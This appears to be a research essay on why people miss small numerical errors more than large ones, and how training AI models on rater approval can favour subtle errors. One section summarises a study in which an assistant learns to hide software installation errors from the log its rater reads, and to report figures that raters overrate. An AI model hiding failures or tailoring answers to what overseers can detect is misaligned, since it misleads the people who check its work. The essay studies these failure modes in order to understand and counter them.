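# Why small numerical errors escape human oversight more easily than large ones

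## What makes a numerical error small, and how people check numbers

A numerical error is a difference between a stated value and the true one. Accounts, prescriptions, research papers and AI output all contain such errors, and organisations rely on people to find them before anyone acts on the numbers. These people rarely recalculate a figure. More often they check whether it looks about right, which seems much more likely to catch a total that is ten times too high than one that is ten percent too high. If so, the errors that people miss are disproportionately the small ones. This matters more now that developers train AI models on human approval, because such training penalises only the errors that somebody notices.

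### Four meanings of size

Suppose a report should give a total of 1,000, and instead gives 1,100, or 2,000, or 10,000.

| Reported total | Absolute error | Relative error | Change on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 100 | 10% | one digit altered |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% | one digit altered |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900% | one zero added |

The absolute error is the difference between the stated and the true value. An absolute error of 100 matters in a total of 1,000 but hardly at all in a total of a million. Relative error divides the difference by the true value, and from here on "size" means relative error unless otherwise stated. Relative error is larger for a number that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor. If the true total is 1,000, a stated total of 100 has a relative error of minus 90%, while 10,000 has a relative error of plus 900%. Thimbleby and Cairns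 (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, avoid this by using a ratio. They call a number "out by r" if the intended value divided by the final one, or the other way round, is at least r. By that measure, 100 and 10,000 are equally wrong. Both are scale errors, meaning errors by a power of ten.

Surface distance is how different two numbers look on the page. The three wrong totals are nearly equal on this measure, each about one keystroke from the right answer. Numbers that look very different can also be close in value. For example, 999 shares no digit with 1,000 but is off by only a tenth of a percent. Thimbleby and Cairns cite a hospital case in which someone programmed an infusion pump for 68 mL an hour instead of 6.8, and the patient died the next day. The pump's decimal key needed more force than its digit keys. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*,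 a study in a neonatal intensive care unit, found six decimal slips among 21 error reports, and five of the six produced a tenfold infusion rate. Thimbleby and Cairns also showed that in Excel, a stray full stop after 3.1 turns the entry into text, which the sum function counts as zero, so the total is wrong even though the cell looks almost normal.

Consequence is the effect an error has on whoever uses the number, and none of the other measures determines it. A dose 2% above the prescribed one is usually harmless. Overstating a vote share of 49.5% by 2% of its value gives 50.5%, which turns a losing candidate into the winner. Thimbleby and Cairns judge that a twofold error in an intravenous chemotherapy drug is probably far more serious than a tenfold error in counting vitamin C pills, as well as harder to notice. Auditors judge consequence by materiality, the size above which a misstatement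 could change a reader's decision.

### Plausibility checks and recomputation

A manager who expects a total of about 1,000, give or take half, will question a reported total of 10,000 or 2,000 but accept 1,100. This is a plausibility check, in which the manager compares the number with a rough expectation without recalculating it. A colleague who adds up the column again and gets 1,000 will see that all three totals are wrong. This is recomputation, which also includes tracing a number to its source. Because the comparison is exact, recomputation catches a 10% error as reliably as a tenfold one, provided the colleague adds correctly.

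Financial auditors similarly distinguish analytical procedures from tests of details. In a letter to the US audit regulator, the audit firm RSM said the difference is that analytical procedures involve developing expectations.

People use both kinds of check when they review AI work. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience examine analyses by an AI assistant, most of which contained real errors. One participant thought that 2,800 incoming flights "felt like a lot" for a day and went looking for the reason. The assistant had counted bookings instead of flights, which inflated the total enough to look odd. Other participants repeated the assistant's filtering steps on the data and compared results. But a plausibility check depends on the quality of the reviewer's expectation. One participant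 formed an expectation partly from the assistant's own explanation and code, saw that the result matched, and accepted a wrong answer.

Whether an error stands out depends on the checker as well as on the error's size. An error is conspicuous to a checker who usually notices it and subtle to one who usually misses it. Anyone who remembers that two odd numbers have an odd product can reject 7 × 3 = 24 without knowing the answer, although 24 is only 14% too high. In the neonatal study, a pump delivered norepinephrine at 0.3 mL an hour instead of the prescribed 0.03. A person who does not know the usual rate for a newborn has no reason to question either number.

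People check plausibility first partly because it takes almost no effort. Isberner and Richter, discussing experiments on reading, argue that readers monitor a sentence's plausibility even when nobody has asked them to evaluate it. For arithmetic, Lemaire and Fayol (1995) concluded in *When Plausibility Judgments Supersede Fact Retrieval* that people prefer judging plausibility to recalling the answer, both early on and when the answer does not come to mind quickly. Both findings concern short items in a laboratory. A page of figures from an AI system takes far longer to recompute than a product of two digits, which ought to strengthen the preference for judging plausibility.

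Recomputation also has to be worth the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts a similar trade-off into a model. A worker receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability q. After V minutes of checking, the worker has found an error that is there with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error caught costs R minutes to repair, and an error missed costs c minutes later on. The first minute of checking pays for itself only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than one, which gives a threshold error rate of

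q† = κ/(c − R).

The worker should not check a draft if its probability of being wrong, q, is below the threshold q†. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%, and the best checking time for a draft with a 5% chance of being wrong is almost nine minutes.

The cost c often falls on somebody else, which probably explains much light checking. A checker who counts only one of those ten hours has a threshold of 10%, and for that checker the best amount of checking on the same drafts is zero. Misplaced trust has a similar effect. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used AI reviewers with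 explicit costs, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show that people behave this way. The model also gives every error the same κ, although in practice a tenfold error may take a second to see while a 10% error may require checking the source document.

Researchers' reports of how they check results fit this picture fairly well. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts in which researchers described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they judged the result. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5%, comparing the result with a known one in 7.5%, and checking the mathematics by hand in 1.2%. One respondent admitted to reading the code less as it grew longer and more complicated. These are recollections about code, and respondents may have left out checks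 they thought too obvious to mention. A participant in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of AI-assisted data analysis, wanted to verify everything but found this "not always possible or feasible".

Gu and colleagues let participants work at their own pace, after a tutorial that contained a deliberate mistake. Under those conditions, 41 of 52 checks began with the assistant's procedure, and participants often asked whether the data made sense only after something looked wrong. People can check thoroughly when thoroughness is the task, but in most jobs they are busy with other work.

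### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of errors that a checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct values that the checker flags. Researchers usually measure detection with seeded errors, which they plant so that they know the place and size of each.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these results don't show how useful the systems are. A checker who flagged every number would catch every numerical error but be no help to anyone. The system that caught 71 may be better at identifying errors, or it may just flag more, and the combined results include every system's false alarms.

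In *EduPanel (2026)*, a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts who reviewed the system's ratings caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. A checker with those rates who reviewed 1,000 figures, 20 of them wrong, would flag about 9 of the wrong figures and 98 of the right ones, so roughly one flag in twelve would mark a real error. A busy person who meets eleven false alarms for each real error may well stop following up the flags.

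Another common measure is precision, the share of flags that are correct. In *To Err Is Human (2025)*, an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also raised 316 flags on published papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. Precision depends on how common errors are in the material, and converting it into a false alarm rate requires knowing how many correct statements the checker did not flag.

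Tightening a plausibility check to catch more errors also makes it flag more correct numbers. The manager who tolerated a deviation of 50% could catch the 1,100 by querying any total more than 5% from the expected one, but would then also query the correct total in every year when business really moved by more than 5%. A fair comparison between large and small errors therefore holds the checker's tolerance fixed.

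### Who checks AI output

A rater is a person whose judgments of a model's outputs are used to score or train it. Raters see a prompt and one or more answers, and may not have access to the documents behind a figure. A reviewer checks an output before it is used, and is better placed to catch errors because they know what the number is for and often have the sources, though they may not open them. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. An auditor can later compare both briefs with the filings and count the errors each analyst missed, but by then someone may have acted on the wrong figures.

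Of these people, raters have the most direct influence on training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions and answer questions.
2. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score predicting human approval.
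3. The language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the standard form of the second step, the reward model fits its scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters. Take two answers that are identical except that one gives the total as 1,000 and the other as 10,000. If raters choose the correct answer 95% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it about 2.9 points higher. Now let the wrong total be 1,100, and let raters split evenly because neither number looks odd. The two scores come out equal, and the reward does nothing to favour the true total.

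Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is only one part of how developers now train models after the initial training on text. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards where a program can check the answer. If the program requires an exact match, an answer of 1,100 fails just as 10,000 does.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the detection rate rises with error size, so the detection curve, which plots one against the other, slopes upward. Two studies show early signs of this. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the false rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* reports that almost every AI reviewer tested caught, on average, a larger share of blatant planted errors than of subtle ones. Neither result settles the claim for people reading numbers,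 because the first study measured errors in rating points rather than as relative errors, and the second tested software.

The second claim, selective removal, is that optimising a model for approval removes conspicuous errors and leaves subtle ones. It does not follow from the first. Suppose raters reject every 10,000 and never notice a 1,100. The effect of training then depends on what causes each error. If both result from careless copying of figures, training that suppresses careless copying removes both, including the one raters never noticed. If the 10,000 comes from misread units and the 1,100 from a row left out of the sum, training may fix the first and leave the second. The reward model might also fail to learn a distinction that raters did make, or exact checks elsewhere in training might remove the subtle errors.

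Selective removal could happen even if the first claim were false. Raters who do not know the normal range of a quantity may miss a scale error but catch a small slip that breaks an obvious rule, and training on their approval would then tend to leave the scale error in place. The share of subtle errors can also grow without their number increasing, because the total number of errors may have fallen.

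## How detection that depends on size changes which errors remain

A simple model of a plausibility check shows why the detection rate should rise with error size, and how steeply. We can use the resulting rates in models of repeated review and of training on approval. The input numbers below are illustrative. The laboratory experiments in the next section measure real detection rates.

### The detection curve of a plausibility check

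How well a plausibility check works depends on how accurately the checker can guess the true value and how large a gap the checker tolerates. A log scale suits both quantities because it places double the true value and half the true value equally far from the true value.

Suppose the checker's estimate of the log of the true value is right on average and varies around it with standard deviation s, following a normal distribution. The checker flags a figure when its log lies more than t from that estimate. Write d for the log of the ratio between the stated and the true value. The gap that the checker sees is then d minus the checker's own estimation error, and the checker flags the figure if this gap is above t or below −t. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives the detection rate:

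p(d) = Φ((d − t)/s) + Φ((−d − t)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a correct figure d is zero, and the formula gives the false alarm rate, 2Φ(−t/s).

If s = 0.3 and t = 0.6 in natural logarithms, about two-thirds of the checker's estimates fall within a factor of 1.35 of the truth, and the checker queries any figure more than 1.8 times the estimate or less than 0.55 times it.

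| Stated figure | d | Chance that the checker flags it | Size × chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 10% too high | 0.10 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 50% too high | 0.41 | 26% | 0.37 |
| 75% too high | 0.56 | 45% | 0.42 |
| Twice the true value | 0.69 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Three times the true value | 1.10 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Ten times the true value | 2.30 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The checker queries a figure with a 10% error barely more often than a correct one, so most of the 6% are caught by chance.

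A stricter tolerance does little to help. If the checker halves t to 0.3, the detection rate for a 10% error rises to 34%, but the false alarm rate rises to 32%. More precise estimates help much more. A checker whose estimates are ten times as precise, with s = 0.03 and t = 0.06, catches a 10% error 88% of the time and still queries only 5% of correct figures. The formula depends only on the ratios d/s and t/s, so whether an error is large or small depends on how precisely the checker can estimate the figure. Even a tenfold error can pass if the checker knows too little. With s = 1.5, a typical estimate is off by a factor of four or more, and a checker who keeps the false alarm rate at 5% detects a tenfold error only 32% of the time. Someone who does not know the usual infusion rate for a newborn is in about this position.

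The formula also assumes that the stated figure does not influence the checker's estimate. This assumption failed for the participant in Gu and colleagues' study who formed an expectation from the AI assistant's own explanation. If the checker's estimate moves halfway towards the stated figure on the log scale, the checker sees only half of d, and the detection rate for a doubling falls from 62% to 20%. The checker still catches a tenfold error 97% of the time.

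Recomputation corresponds to values of s and t close to zero, which make the detection curve flat. The effect of size therefore comes from the method of checking and would disappear if people recomputed everything. But even a program might not compare numbers exactly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. One audit in the survey found a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

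### Which undetected errors cost most

If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, the expected loss is proportional to the error's size times its chance of escaping detection, which is the product in the last column of the table. This product is largest for figures about 75% too high, because smaller errors do less harm and larger ones are more likely to be caught. If harm instead grows with the square of the error, the peak moves to figures slightly more than double the true value.

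These losses are per error, and a checker should also consider how common errors of each size are. If 10% errors are five times as common as 75% errors, they cause slightly more undetected loss in total. Many errors that are nearly impossible to see can therefore cause more total loss than a few moderate ones, even though each one causes less.

### Repeated review

Now let several reviewers check the same material in turn, correcting every error they find. If f(m) is the number of errors of size m at the start and p(m) the detection rate for that size, the number left after n independent reviews is

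f(m)(1 − p(m))^n.

Suppose a set of documents contains 50 small, 30 medium and 20 large errors, and each reviewer catches 10% of the small ones, 40% of the medium ones and 80% of the large ones.

| Reviews | Small | Medium | Large | Total | Share small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 18 | 4 | 67 | 67% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 52.1 | 78% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 43.1 | 85% |

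After three reviews, about 43 errors remain, and 85% of them are small. There are fewer small errors than before, as well as fewer large ones. The reviews removed small errors more slowly, so someone who looked only at the remaining errors might wrongly conclude that the process had introduced small ones.

The pattern can also mislead a manager who uses the number of corrections to judge how many errors are left. The first reviewer finds 33 errors and the second about 15, leaving 52. A manager who assumes that every error is equally easy to find would infer from this drop that there were about 60 errors at the start and that 12 remain. The second reviewer finds fewer mostly because the first has already found the easy ones.

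If each of three reviewers instead recomputed the figures and caught 60% of errors regardless of size, only about 6 errors would remain, and half would be small, as at the start.

This all assumes that reviewers miss errors independently. Reviewers with the same expectations tend to miss the same errors, so a second review adds less than the formula predicts. This may be especially true of AI reviewers. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading AI judges are so correlated that the nine together are equivalent to about two independent votes. In the example above, nine independent reviews would leave about 20 errors, while two would leave 52.

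### Training on approval

A reviewer who corrects an error removes it, but training that makes one wrong answer less likely must make other answers more likely. The right answer may become more likely if the model has learned it. Otherwise, the probability shifts to other wrong answers, mostly those that people approve.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and derives the output probabilities that strike the best balance between reward and drift:

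π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so differences in reward have a larger effect when β is lower.

Suppose the model can only answer certain questions wrongly, perhaps because the necessary data are missing and it always gives a number anyway. At the start, 50% of its answers contain a small error, 30% a medium one and 20% a large one. If the reward is the share of raters who approve an answer, the reviewers' detection rates above give rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the three starting shares by about 90, 20 and 2.7. After rescaling, small errors make up 87% of answers, medium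 ones 12% and large ones 1%.

After three reviews, small errors made up 85% of the errors that remained, but their number had fallen from 50 to 36. With the trained model, both their share and their number rose, to 87% and to 87 in 100 answers. Nobody taught the model to make small errors, but it had to answer, and the raters objected least to answers with small errors.

The first process is filtering and the second is substitution, and the difference is what happens after a rejection. An editor filters by deleting a suspicious figure, and substitutes by asking an AI system to try again until the figure looks right. With the same detection rates and questions that the system always gets wrong, substitution would leave small errors in 67 of 100 answers, up from 50, without any training.

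A weaker penalty would let small errors rise further, to 61% of answers with β = 1 and more than 99% with β = 0.05. Lambert notes that many developers removed the penalty when training models to reason, partly because the rewards there were less prone to over-optimisation. Removing it is reasonable when the reward comes from an exact check of the final answer, but without the penalty, a plausibility check would push the model all the way to whichever answers the check scores highest.

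On most questions a model has some chance of being right. Suppose raters approve 95% of correct answers and the model's errors start in the same proportions as before.

| Correct answers before training | Correct after | Small errors before | Small errors after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 69% | 25% | 27% | 50% | 31% |
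| 80% | 90% | 10% | 9% | 20% | 10% |

In the middle row, training reduces total errors by more than a third, but small errors become slightly more common. With these numbers, small errors increase if the model starts out less than about 60% correct and decrease if it starts out better. Raters can hardly tell correct answers from small errors, so training raises the odds of a correct answer against a small error by a factor of only 1.3. It raises the odds of a small error against a large one by a factor of 33.

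### Raters who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more general theory of what goes wrong when raters lack information. In their model, an AI system's actions lead to a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′|o) about which sequences s′ could have produced it. The rater then judges by the expected value under that belief:

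G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′.

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. With unlimited comparisons, the best policy (a system's way of choosing what to do) by its standard is the one with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the events that the policy brings about. The developer wants a high J, which is the same average for G.

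Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a sequence as G_obs − G when this is positive, and the underestimation error as G − G_obs when that is positive. J_obs − J therefore equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the policy that is really best. Its J_obs − J is then larger, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation rises along with J_obs, though the name does not imply that the system intends to deceive anyone. They call it overjustification when underestimation falls at the expense of true value.

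In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log does not mention a package, the rater thinks the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the message. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, the assistant learns through RLHF to hide its errors. In simulations, the assistant switched between hiding and not hiding exactly where the theory predicted. In another example, the rater is too suspicious of a short log, and the assistant learns to produce a long one that the rater would prefer not to see.

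The theory also applies to numbers. Suppose a correct total is worth 1, a wrong total is worth 0, and a rater sees the total but not the figures that were added. If the true total is 1,000 and the rater is 90% sure that 1,100 is correct, the rater overestimates that answer by 0.9. The same rater hardly overestimates 10,000, because it seems almost certainly wrong. Training on this rater's approval favours answers that the rater overestimates, which are by definition subtle errors.

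Detection that depends on size can also teach a model to avoid correct answers. Suppose sales tripled from 1,000 last year to 3,000, but raters expect about 1,000. The checker with s = 0.3 would query the correct figure 95% of the time and accept last year's figure 95% of the time, although it is now 67% too low. A model that learns to report 1,000 gives a false answer that raters overestimate and avoids a true one that they would underestimate, so it shows both failures the paper describes. The effect is probably worst for unusual results, which are often the reason someone asks.

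If raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, J_obs would equal J, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A rater would have to know how often a normal-looking total from this model was wrong, and update that figure as training changed the model. Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's belief into the training, which produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, which involved hidden installation errors, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to recover the true values.

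The theorem compares ideal policies after unlimited feedback from raters who choose according to a simple formula, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in practice. It also doesn't refer to relative error, so it covers unrecognised scale errors as well as small errors.

### When training removes errors of every size

A real model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so training that changes the likelihood of one answer can also change the likelihood of others. The training formula leaves this out and treats each answer as a separate option whose likelihood can change independently. Because the parameters are shared, a single fault, such as inaccurate copying, can cause errors of every size. A model that sometimes reads the wrong row of a table makes a large error where neighbouring rows differ greatly and a small one where they are similar. If training against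 the large errors leads it to read the right row, both kinds of error stop.

This is a serious objection to selective removal, and a version of it has some theoretical support. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward. The outcome depends on the checker's detection rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) minus its false alarm rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). In the model, wrong answers eventually die out if this difference is positive, however small, and take over if it is negative. When the researchers trained a small model on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts.

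By this account, a poor checker slows learning without changing the final result, but the delay can be very long. For a 10% error, the checker with s = 0.3 has a detection rate only 1.1 percentage points above its false alarm rate. According to the equation in Rad and colleagues, when half of a model's answers contain such an error, those answers disappear about forty times more slowly than under a perfect checker. Tenfold errors disappear almost as fast as under a perfect checker. A developer who stops training after a normal length of time would therefore find the large errors gone and most of the small ones still there, even if longer training would have removed them all.

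Small errors may even increase before they decrease. The paper builds on the replicator equation, a model of natural selection in which an answer becomes more common whenever its reward is above the current average. In the earlier example of a model that starts out 50% correct, raters approve 81% of its answers overall and 90% of those with small errors, so small errors spread at first. They begin to decline only when the large and medium errors have disappeared enough for average approval to rise above 90%. A penalty for drift can halt the process before that point.

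The theory in Rad and colleagues also requires that the model sometimes gives the right answer. If it never does, there is no correct answer to reinforce, so learning on that question never starts. The model could then improve on that question only through a skill it shares with related questions, as in the example of the table rows.

Another requirement is that the checker's mistakes be random. A plausibility check makes predictable ones, since it passes the same small error nearly every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with an exact checker. When it accepted every answer within a fixed relative error, accuracy improved for a while and then stalled below that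 level. By about step 50, almost all the remaining wrong answers were within the tolerance, so the checker accepted them. The training method relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question, and hardly any were left.

These models did gain skill, but the gain stopped roughly where the checker stopped detecting errors. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted errors unevenly around the correct answer, but only plateaued when it accepted them evenly, even though the even checker accepted more wrong answers overall. A person who looks for figures that are too high but seldom for ones that are too low might create a similar risk, though nobody in this experiment checked answers by eye.

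An experiment on programming gives the objection more support. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on tasks that came with about three tests each, and identical models with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The weaker tests accepted many wrong programs, and in one model family about half of the programs accepted in error had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained on the weaker tests had a success rate on new tasks only 0.2 percentage points lower. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third, and untrained models already produced the same wrong programs. The weak tests preserved existing errors without making them more common, which is closer to filtering than to substitution. Longer training or larger models might give a different result, and a bug that three tests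 miss is not necessarily small.

Much therefore depends on whether the model can already find the right answer and whether the checker can recognise it. Hard questions are the most worrying on both counts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of an AI checker that worked without a reference answer. Its detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The survey reports these figures separately, but if both the 17% and the 49% applied to the same questions, the checker would approve 83% of wrong answers and only 51% of right ones. Training on its approval would then make the model worse at those questions, even as it reduced errors of every size on easier ones.

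## Laboratory experiments on noticing wrong numbers

The formula for a plausibility check predicts that people notice large errors more often than small ones. Psychologists have tested a version of this prediction with short arithmetic problems. In one type of experiment, participants judge whether a statement such as 271 + 182 < 458 is true. They usually answer faster and more accurately when the sum is further from the comparison value, which psychologists call the split effect. The effect also appears in multiplication. For example, people reject 3 × 6 = 22 more easily than 3 × 6 = 20 (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Related consistent lures increase the judgment of multiplication facts*).

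### The split effect

In *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge whether sums were above or below 100, and varied how far the sums were from 100.

| Distance from 100 | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 | 82.6% | 849 ms |
| 11 or 15 | 97.4% | 652 ms |
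| 21 or 25 | 96.9% | 615 ms |

Someone who guessed every time would be right about half the time. If participants guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it for about 65% of the closest sums, where they scored 82.6%, and for about 94% of the others.

Almost all of the improvement came between the first two rows. Moving the sum from 11 or 15 away to 21 or 25 away saved another 37 milliseconds but did not improve accuracy.

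In *Different brain mechanisms mediate two strategies in arithmetic*, El Yagoubi, Lemaire and Besson (2002) asked participants to compare the sums of 240 additions with 100. Half the sums were 2% or 5% away from 100, and half were 10% or 15% away. From the answers and recordings of electrical activity in the brain, they concluded that people may estimate when the sum is far from 100 but calculate it fully when it is close. Xiang and colleagues think their own participants did the same and estimated at both of the larger distances, which would explain why the last increase in distance helped so little.

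However, a single strategy could explain the accuracy figures. If a person always estimated, and the estimates varied around the true sum with a standard deviation of 3.4, they would fall on the correct side of 100 for about 82.6% of the closest sums and more than 99.9% of the easier ones. Participants actually got about 3% of the easier sums wrong, perhaps because they pressed the wrong key or stopped paying attention. The case for two strategies therefore depends on the brain recordings and the response times, though a person who keeps estimating until they feel sure would also take longer over close sums.

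Under both explanations, the detection curve rises steeply and then flattens. The steep part is at differences of a few percent, whereas for the illustrative checker with s = 0.3 it was near a doubling. The formula predicts this for people who can estimate a sum about nine times as precisely as that checker.

In *Age-related differences in arithmetic problem-verification strategies*, Duverne and Lemaire tested 138 adults between 20 and 80 and found that the split effect was also weaker in older people, especially on harder sums. Slower mental processing accounted for most of the age difference.

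If people do switch to exact calculation for close sums, this protects them against small errors only when they know their estimate is too rough. Participants in these experiments had to decide on every sum, and they knew to be careful when one seemed close to 100. A manager who expects about 1,000 and reads 1,050 has no such warning, because 1,050 could easily be correct.

### A calculator that gives wrong answers

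LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested whether students notice wrong numbers when nobody has asked them to look. They told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program, and gave them an on-screen calculator that displayed wrong answers to certain problems. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. Another asked how much a student paid per credit hour if tuition for 12 hours was $6,766. Half the students saw these word problems, and the other half saw only the arithmetic, such as "1,994 minus 1,942".

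A student showed suspicion by typing the whole problem into the calculator again, or by submitting the right answer after seeing the wrong one. The researchers counted only students who had used the calculator on that problem.

In Study 1, the calculator added 15% to the two answers for 120 students, while another 120 had a calculator that worked. In Study 2, it added 120% for 120 students at a different university. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 122 students and offered them a chance to win a prize for good performance. Studies 2 and 3 also included two problems where the displayed answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic.

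| Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Relative error | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 52 | 60 | 15% | 20 of 94 (21%) | – | – |
| Age | 52 | 114 | 119% | – | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Tuition | 563.83 | 648 | 15% | 8 of 109 (7%) | – | – |
| Tuition | 563.83 | 1,240 | 120% | – | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | −200% | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
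| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 667% | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. For Study 3, the paper reports 53 of 96 as 52.21% and 28 of 94 as 38.30%. These percentages don't match the counts, but readers are unlikely to notice unless they do the division.

Most students with the faulty calculator accepted answers that were 15% too high. Some were suspicious enough to retype a problem, and this was at least partly a response to the wrong answers, because only about 2% of the students with a working calculator retyped the age problem and none retyped the tuition problem. But when the researchers asked for feedback at the end of Study 1, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator said they had suspected it.

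Before Study 2, the researchers tested errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% in pilot studies. Only the 120% error raised suspicion substantially. The pilots had 61 participants in total, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate increase in suspicion at the smaller errors.

Even in Study 2, 94 of the 110 students who used the calculator for the tuition problem showed no suspicion of its answer. At $1,240 an hour, 12 credit hours would cost nearly $15,000, more than twice what the student in the problem had paid.

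The counts may also overstate how many errors the students would have corrected. Retyping a problem counted as suspicion even if the student then accepted the answer, and the calculator gave the same wrong answer each time. But some students may have had doubts without acting on them.

### Why a larger error was not enough

Suspicion on the age problem rose from 21% to 61% as the error grew from 15% to about 120%, but LaCour and colleagues interpret this rise cautiously. When they analysed the studies together, students in Studies 2 and 3 were significantly more suspicious than those in Study 1. But when the analysis allowed the effect of wording to differ between studies, the increase appeared only among students given word problems. The larger error made no significant difference for students who saw only the arithmetic.

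In Study 2, word problems multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. This makes sense for the age problem, because a woman born in 1942 could not have been 114 in 1994, whereas people would notice the error in "1,994 minus 1,942 equals 114" only if they thought about the subtraction. In Study 1, word problems had no significant effect, probably because a grandmother of 60 doesn't seem odd.

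Size and knowledge therefore seem to work together, as the ratio d/s in the formula implies, but the evidence for this is limited. All the students within each study saw the same size of error, so comparing sizes also means comparing different groups of students, and Study 1 took place at a different university. Only two problems had the 15% and 120% errors. The non-significant result doesn't show that size had no effect on students who saw only the arithmetic, especially since the combined analysis left out the half of the Study 1 students whose calculators displayed answers after a delay. An experiment that showed each student several error sizes, assigned at random, would be much more informative.

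The results also show that the formula is incomplete. It predicts that a checker who queries 2% of correct answers and 21% of answers that are 15% too high will query almost every answer that is more than double the true value. In Study 2, only 61% of the students queried such an answer on the age problem, and only 15% did on the tuition problem.

The simplest explanation is that many students did not compare the answer with anything. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating and rarely evaluated it afterwards. If 40% of a group never check, the group's detection rate levels off at 60% or lower, however large the errors become.

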